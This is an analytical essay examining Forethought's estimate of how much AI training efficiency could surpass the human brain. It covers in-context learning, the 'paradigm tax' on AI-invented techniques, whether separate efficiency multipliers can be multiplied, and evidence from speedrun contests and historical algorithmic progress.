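AI has narrowed the gap most in learning from the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool right after reading its instructions, with no change to its weights.

One of the fairest comparisons between AI and human learners uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the internet. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built a test around it, using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, given all of this in its context window, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that models got nearly all the benefit from the translated sentences and very little from the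 explanations of grammar. So the model learned from the same amount of data as a person, but probably not in the way a student would.

The ability to learn from context takes a lot of text to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test BabyLM models by giving them instructions, but found that the models had too little training data to learn reliably from context. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 5 to 9 times the number of words that Frank's keen reader meets by the age of 20, so models start learning to learn after only about one OOM more text than people, though they need much more to do it well.

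In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson writes that learning in context is already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, though it has some big weaknesses. He thinks that for complicated jobs a model would need to build up a list of internal "thoughts" as it works, rather than words. If that succeeds, AI could match people at learning a new job even if its original training still needed as much data as before.

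### The brain as proof that it can be done

Davidson treats people as proof that an algorithm with human sample efficiency exists. He also thinks AI companies are far better placed to find one than evolution was. Evolution did not select human brains for abstract mathematics, yet brains that evolved for life on the savanna can do it. A company can aim for general learning directly by developing a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, and repeating this until the method transfers.

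This search would be very fast. A company that can run 1e21 FLOP per second could simulate the computation of a human lifetime in about 17 minutes, or 30,000 lifetimes in a year. Most tests could be much smaller, although improvements that look good in small tests often shrink in large ones.

Human learning shows that greater sample efficiency is possible, but not how long it will take to find methods that achieve it. Davidson is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved, and whether training from scratch will ever match people. Patel suspects that sample efficiency has hardly improved, and that most recent progress has come from more and better data. Kim and colleagues estimated that better training methods have reduced the data needed by a factor of about 5 when computation is plentiful. Larger models add less than another factor of 10, while the human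 advantage is a factor of thousands or more. Davidson's case therefore also depends on other approaches working, such as learning in context, synthetic data, or a new kind of AI.

The brain is also not proof that gains beyond human level are possible. Several of Forethought's multipliers come from giving a brain-like learner something that AI already has, such as thousands of lifetimes of data, shared weights and non-local updates. If nobody finds an algorithm as good as the brain's, ASARA gains nothing more from these. If we also exclude the gap between ASARA and the brain, the variation between humans, and coordination, only better data and fundamental improvements remain. By Forethought's figures, these two are worth 1.5 to 5 OOMs, compared with 6 to 16 for the full estimate.

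Patel points out that an AI company can use enormous amounts of data to teach a model one skill and still profit, because the model then uses that skill in billions of conversations. This works for common tasks but not for problems that come up only once. Research consists largely of such problems, so a failure to match human sample efficiency would matter more for this estimate than for AI companies.

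### Techniques that nobody has written about

In his essay, Davidson dates the start of an intelligence explosion to the point when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would by then be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the researchers, so if the two groups made equal progress, the AIs would probably be worse at something else. He expects that to be sample efficiency, as it is now.

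Such AIs would be good at today's methods because people have written so much about them. A model learns about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, rather than from the original paper. When AI invents a successor, none of that material will exist, and adding a few AI-written papers to the next model's training won't replace it. These AIs could therefore be worse than human researchers at using techniques that AIs invented, even if they match them on older ones. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax". Companies could generate large amounts of varied material about each new technique, or avoid the problem by passing over some promising ideas, but either would slow progress.

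The computation needed to write the extra training material looks manageable. Suppose a model has to read 10 billion tokens to master a new technique, and the AI writing them has 1e13 parameters (about the best size for a 1e28 FLOP training run) and thinks for 100 tokens per token it keeps. Writing the material then takes about 2e25 FLOP, or 0.2% of ASARA's training computation. Getting the content right is harder. Physicists understand general relativity much better today than Einstein did in 1917, and an AI that has only just found a technique may not know enough to write 10 billion useful tokens about it. It can run experiments to learn more, but these use computation too. Human experts could help at first, since they need fewer examples, but they would struggle to keep up.

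Davidson expects the tax to slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because the tax disappears once AI learns as efficiently as people do. That seems right if AI reaches that point. But a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's would itself be a technique nobody has written about, and AI would have to develop it while still bad at mastering new techniques. The tax would therefore be highest while AI gains the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to catch up with the brain, before any gains beyond human learning become available.

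## Whether the multipliers can be multiplied

The product of the multipliers on Forethought's list can be wrong even if each multiplier is correct. Suppose better data alone cuts the computation needed for training to a third, and a better learning rule alone cuts it to half. Together they cut it to a sixth only if the new rule still halves the computation for a learner that already has the better data.

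To get a correct product, one has to add the improvements one at a time and measure each, in the same unit, against a learner that already has the earlier ones. The order doesn't affect the total, but it can change how much each improvement seems to contribute. Forethought instead compares each of its seven gains with an ordinary human learner. The product of those figures is right only if no gain depends on the others.

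Multiplying the multipliers together can give the wrong result because two of them describe the same gain, because two different gains each reduce the other's effect, or because the multipliers are in different units.

Optimisers, the parts of a training program that decide how to change the weights, provide an extreme example of counting the same gain repeatedly. In the comparison described earlier, Wen and colleagues list ten new optimisers whose inventors reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW, the standard method. Multiplying these speed-ups gives more than 1,000, but most of the ten are rival ways of doing the same job, and the best optimiser in the comparison was only 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

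Even for a single improvement, the measured gain depends on the unit, such as data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, one of the most successful newer optimisers. Muon performed better in every main comparison when both used the same amount of data, but AdamW performed better on language models when both had the same training time, because Muon's calculations took up over half of that time.

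Upward and downward gains also differ. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers and fitted a curve to each kind. The curves imply that a transformer can match an LSTM trained with 1e17 FLOP using about one-fourteenth of the computation, while an LSTM would need about 37 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 1e17 FLOP. The same invention is therefore a gain of 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) downward and 1.6 upward. Davidson knew of no data on upward gains. This comparison provides a small amount, and it suggests that records of downward gains can understate upward ones.

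### An example with the scaling law

The Chinchilla formula shows how two gains can weaken each other. Take the undertrained brain from the earlier calculation, with 1e14 parameters, 1e9 data points and 6e23 FLOP of training. Suppose that better teaching makes each data point worth ten ordinary ones, so that 10D replaces D. Suppose also that the learner can have the best split between size and data. Computation stays the same throughout. With DeepMind's rounded constants, the steps are:

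1. With better data alone, the data penalty falls from 1.240 to 410.7/(1e10)^0.28, or 0.651. The size penalty is still 0.007, so the avoidable error falls from 1.247 to 0.658, a factor of 1.9.
2. With the best split, the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.154). Reducing it by a factor of 1.9 would therefore take about 64 times as much computation, so better data alone is worth 1.8 OOMs.
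3. With the best split alone, the avoidable error is 0.239. This is the gain of 4.7 OOMs calculated earlier for longer training.
4. With both, the learner gets as much from C FLOP as it would from 10C with ordinary data. Better data therefore adds exactly 1 OOM to the 4.7, for a total of 5.7.

| Learner with 6e23 FLOP | Size penalty | Data penalty | Avoidable error | Gain in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
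| Brain | 0.007 | 1.240 | 1.247 | 0 |
| Brain with better data | 0.007 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 1.8 |
| Best split, ordinary data | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.239 | 4.7 |
| Best split, better data | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.168 | 5.7 |

Better data alone provides 1.8 OOMs and the best split alone provides 4.7, but together they provide 5.7. Adding the separate gains gives 6.5 OOMs, which overstates the combined gain by a factor of about six. Each gain is smaller when it comes second, at 1.0 OOMs for better data and 3.9 for the best split, because both relieve the brain's shortage of data. The corrected constants give a similar result, with 2.0 and 4.7 OOMs separately and 5.7 together.

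These gains are measured in computation for a learner that always has the best split. The total is much smaller if we instead measure how much more computation a brain-sized network would need when it can only study ordinary data for longer. It would need ten lifetimes, or 1 OOM, to match the better data; about 400 lifetimes, or 2.6 OOMs, to match the best split; and about 1,500 lifetimes, or 3.2 OOMs, to match both. The same learner is therefore 5.7 OOMs better than the brain by the first measure and 3.2 by the second. The 5.7 figure is more suitable because Forethought converts OOMs into years of recent AI progress, and AI developers can choose the size of their networks and the length of training.

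The example also shows that Forethought's multiplier for data quality, which goes up to 300, is ambiguous. If it means that an hour of good teaching is worth 300 ordinary hours, it is still worth a factor of 300 in computation once the learner has the best split. If it means that better data helps a human learner as much as 300 times the computation would, only a factor of about 23 remains once the data shortage is gone.

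### Where the listed gains overlap

The same problems affect much of the list. The table includes the gap from ASARA to the brain because Forethought adds it to the other gains.

| Items | Problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data and data quality | Weaken each other | Both relieve the brain's shortage of data |
| Enough data and relevant data | Weaken each other | Replacing an irrelevant hour with a relevant one works like extra experience |
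| Enough data and weight sharing | Weaken each other | Weight sharing saves computation by reducing the number of examples needed |
| Relevant data and data quality | Partly the same gain | A good selection of texts removes irrelevant and badly written material together |
| Physical constraints and fundamental improvements | Partly the same gain | A better rule for changing synapses could belong to either item |
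| Variation between humans and fundamental improvements | Partly the same gain | Some gene variants may raise ability by improving the learning algorithm |
| Gap from ASARA to the brain and data quality | Partly the same gain | Filtering web text first brings it up to the standard of what educated people read |
| Gap from ASARA to the brain and the gains beyond it | Different units | The gap is a downward gain, while the others are upward |
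| Coordination and all the others | Different units | Coordination raises a team's output, not what one learner gets from a FLOP (copying has a similar problem) |

If two items count some of the same gain, the overlap can range from negligible to the whole of the smaller item. For example, if the only fundamental improvement were a better rule for changing synapses, and the item on physical constraints already included it, the total would fall by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

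The overlaps involving data probably matter most, because data quality and the shortage of data have the widest ranges on the list. The size of the effect depends on the scaling law, though, and nobody knows whether the brain follows one like Chinchilla's.

### Combining the ranges

Forethought combines all the low ends and then all the high ends, which gives an uncut range of 4 to 14 OOMs. One can instead draw a value for each item at random, with every value in its range equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and add the OOMs. The average total is then 9 OOMs, the midpoint of Forethought's range.

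The spread depends on the widths of the seven ranges, which are 4, 0.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 OOMs. A uniform distribution of width w has a variance of w²/12. If the items are independent, their variances add up to 24/12, or 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 OOMs. The shortage of data accounts for 16/24, or two thirds, of the variance, so better estimates of the other six items would do little to narrow the spread.

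The errors are unlikely to be independent, since anyone who thinks the brain is close to optimal will guess low on most of the multipliers. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes 2(1 − ρ) + 8.3ρ.

| Relationship between the errors | Standard deviation, in OOMs | 90% range, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4 | 6.7 to 11.3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2.3 | about 5 to 13 |
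| All items high or low together | 2.9 | 4.5 to 13.5 |

Correlation doesn't change the average, but it makes very low and very high totals more likely. With independent errors, about 1% of draws fall below 6 OOMs and 26% are above 10. When all the items move together, 20% fall below 6 and 40% are above 10.

None of these simulations allows for overlap. Forethought's cut lowers only the top of the range, which amounts to assuming that overlaps remove a factor of 10,000 when all the gains are large and nothing when they are small. Overlaps probably remove more when the gains are larger, but they still remove something when the gains are small. In the scaling-law example, they removed 0.8 OOMs even though the better data was only a tenfold improvement.

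If the multipliers for relevance and quality describe how much an undertrained human learner gains from better data, correcting them for longer training would lower the range from 4 to 14 OOMs to about 3.6 to 12.4. A cut in the same proportion as Forethought's, but applied to every draw, would give an average of 6.4 OOMs and a 90% range of 4.8 to 8.1 if the errors are independent. That range is narrower than Forethought's 4 to 10 and its average is not far from Forethought's midpoint of 7, though the proportion used for the cut is still a guess.

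### Gains that could reinforce each other

Some improvements could be worth more together than the product of their separate gains. The clearest case is an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale. The earlier example of an algorithm that raises the scaling exponent from 0.15 to 0.18 gained 2 OOMs at 1e28 FLOP. If better data and other improvements made those 1e28 FLOP as useful as 1e32, a gain of 4 OOMs, the same algorithm would add 2.8 OOMs. The combined gain would be 6.8 OOMs instead of 6.

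Real algorithms may behave this way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage of these models as a constant factor of 2. Other papers estimate a gain that grows with scale, either 7 times at 1e22 FLOP or 20 times at 1e20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but a constant factor of 2 may be too low. The gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also depends on other improvements, because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from.

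The same note describes an opposite effect. One study it cites found that filtering training data helps when computation is scarce but does harm when there is enough, because a large model can learn something even from poor text. Developers could therefore measure a large gain from data quality in small experiments and a much smaller one at the scale of ASARA.

Gains can also reinforce each other outside learning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks in which slow progress on any one limits the whole. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from a unit of computation on those tasks. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the human researchers. With the model's values, making AI ten times as efficient raises research output by a factor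 of 1.3, because the half that people still do limits output. Raising the share of tasks to 90% instead increases output by a factor of 2.6. Doing both increases it by a factor of 16, whereas the product of the separate gains is 3.3.

This result is about research output, so it can't be included directly in a list of gains in learning per FLOP. But it shows why an OOM of efficiency can't automatically be treated as equivalent to an OOM of capability. Forethought's model represents both efficiency and capability as a single level of software.

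### How real improvements have combined

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separate gains multiply. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error. The newer way of encoding word positions, for example, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.44. Multiplying the separate gains from four groups of changes since 2017 gives 3.55, but reversing all four together showed a combined gain of only 1.33. With the switch from LSTMs to transformers included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

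Those combined gains come from fitted curves. Estimating them from individual training runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Measured in orders of magnitude, the combined gain was between about a quarter and three quarters of the predicted gain, depending on the comparison.

Gundlach and colleagues' result doesn't justify shrinking Forethought's total in the same proportion, because they removed parts from a finished system, while Forethought adds each gain to an unimproved brain. The two methods can err in opposite directions. In the scaling-law example, the true total is 5.7 OOMs, and adding each gain to the brain gave 6.5. Removing better data from the finished learner loses 1.0 OOM and removing the best split loses 3.9, which sum to only 4.9.

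The transformer experiment had the opposite result. Multiplying the effects of removing each part gave more than the true total, as we would expect if the parts work well only together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where the engine might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Their result is good evidence against multiplying separate measurements, but it doesn't show that Forethought's product is too high.

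A comparison of data and training methods is more relevant to the list. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with up to 1e19 FLOP, combining published training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 times and better recipes 3.7 times, which multiply to 44 times. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and data with those of 2025, the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Their reported uncertainty in the yearly rate gives a range of 11 to 20 times for the whole period.

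Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. They found that giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But gains that add in points don't necessarily multiply in computation. If scores rise slowly at first and faster later, the first few points can represent a much larger increase in computation than the next few. The figure of 15 is also imprecise, because the models were small and the score comparison used only one run for each combination.

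A poorly tuned baseline can cause the same gain to be counted twice. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made training twice as fast. Several new optimisers had claimed a twofold speed-up over baselines of this kind. A developer who tuned the old method and then switched to a new optimiser would get much less than a factor of 4, because the two gains overlap. The follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports that Muon saved about 10% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, while a new variant trained 20 to 30% faster, with a lead that grew over longer training.

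### Contests in which gains accumulated

Public contests to train models quickly avoid the problem of separate measurements, because each entry has to beat the previous record with all the earlier improvements available. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed error as fast as they can on eight chips. According to METR (2026), 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. On average, each record was less than 5% faster than the one before.

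*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early steps:

| Change | Time before, in minutes | Time after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and new position encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| Improvements to Muon | 24.9 | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| Several changes to the network | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |

These factors multiply to 2.96, which is the total speed-up from 45 to 15.2 minutes. They would match the total even if the changes interfered with each other, because each factor already includes any interference. Many small gains can therefore combine into a large one, but the contest doesn't show that each change would have had the same effect on its own.

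Much of the 31-fold gain came from catching up with existing research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from that research, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. The record leaves out every idea that failed.

Gundlach's essay *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that nearly all the time saved in the contest came from using fewer FLOP, and that other improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The contest is therefore a reasonable measure of training efficiency for small models. But some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales, and the fixed target encourages contestants to tune for it.

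The total speed-up is even larger in a newer contest, described in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The record time fell 81-fold, from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, while the number of artificial datasets used in training fell 22-fold. Multiplying 81 by 22 would count the data saving twice, because using fewer datasets is one reason training takes less time. If training time is proportional to the number of datasets, the data saving accounts for a factor of 22 and everything else for a factor of about 3.7.

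### The largest gains on record

The totals on Forethought's list are much larger than any well-measured gain in training efficiency.

| Comparison | Period | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers as good as AlexNet, a 2012 network | 2012 to 2019 | 44 | 1.6 |
| Language models as good as GPT-2 | 3 years | about 100 | 2 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024 to 2026 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Tabular speedrun | Contest so far | 81 | 1.9 |
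| Data and training recipes, Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Language models, extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 3,360 | 3.5 |
| Language models, estimate by Ho and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 22,000 | 4.3 |

The two largest figures are the least certain. Ho and colleagues inferred theirs from the results of hundreds of published models, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for bias in this approach could lower the estimate by about an order of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their own figure of 3,360 from experiments with small networks to the amount of computation used in 2023. It would fall to 485 if the difference between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and transformers were 25% smaller than they measured, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger.

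At small scale, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying this by other people's estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts models and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises it to 76-fold. That figure is best treated as rough, because they also found evidence that separate gains may not multiply.

The low end of Forethought's full range, 6 OOMs, is about 50 times the largest estimate in the table, and the high end is nearly 12 OOMs above that estimate. This gap is a reason for caution but doesn't refute Forethought's range, because the records cover a few years of human research, whereas Forethought is estimating what any amount of research could achieve. Most of the records are also downward gains, which were smaller than upward ones in the comparison of LSTMs and transformers.

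The largest gains also came while computation was growing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the orders of magnitude in their extrapolation to two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. With a fixed stock of chips, developers couldn't rely on growing computation to make such changes more valuable. But Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms argues that they could also help an explosion, because each increase in scale may make new algorithms worth finding. An explosion that starts with much more computation than today could therefore have many left to find.

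The price of using AI models is falling much faster than training efficiency has improved. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a trained model, so it can fall when chips get cheaper or when a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the progress in running models more cheaply. A small model trained this way may cost very little to use, but only because someone has already paid to train the large one.
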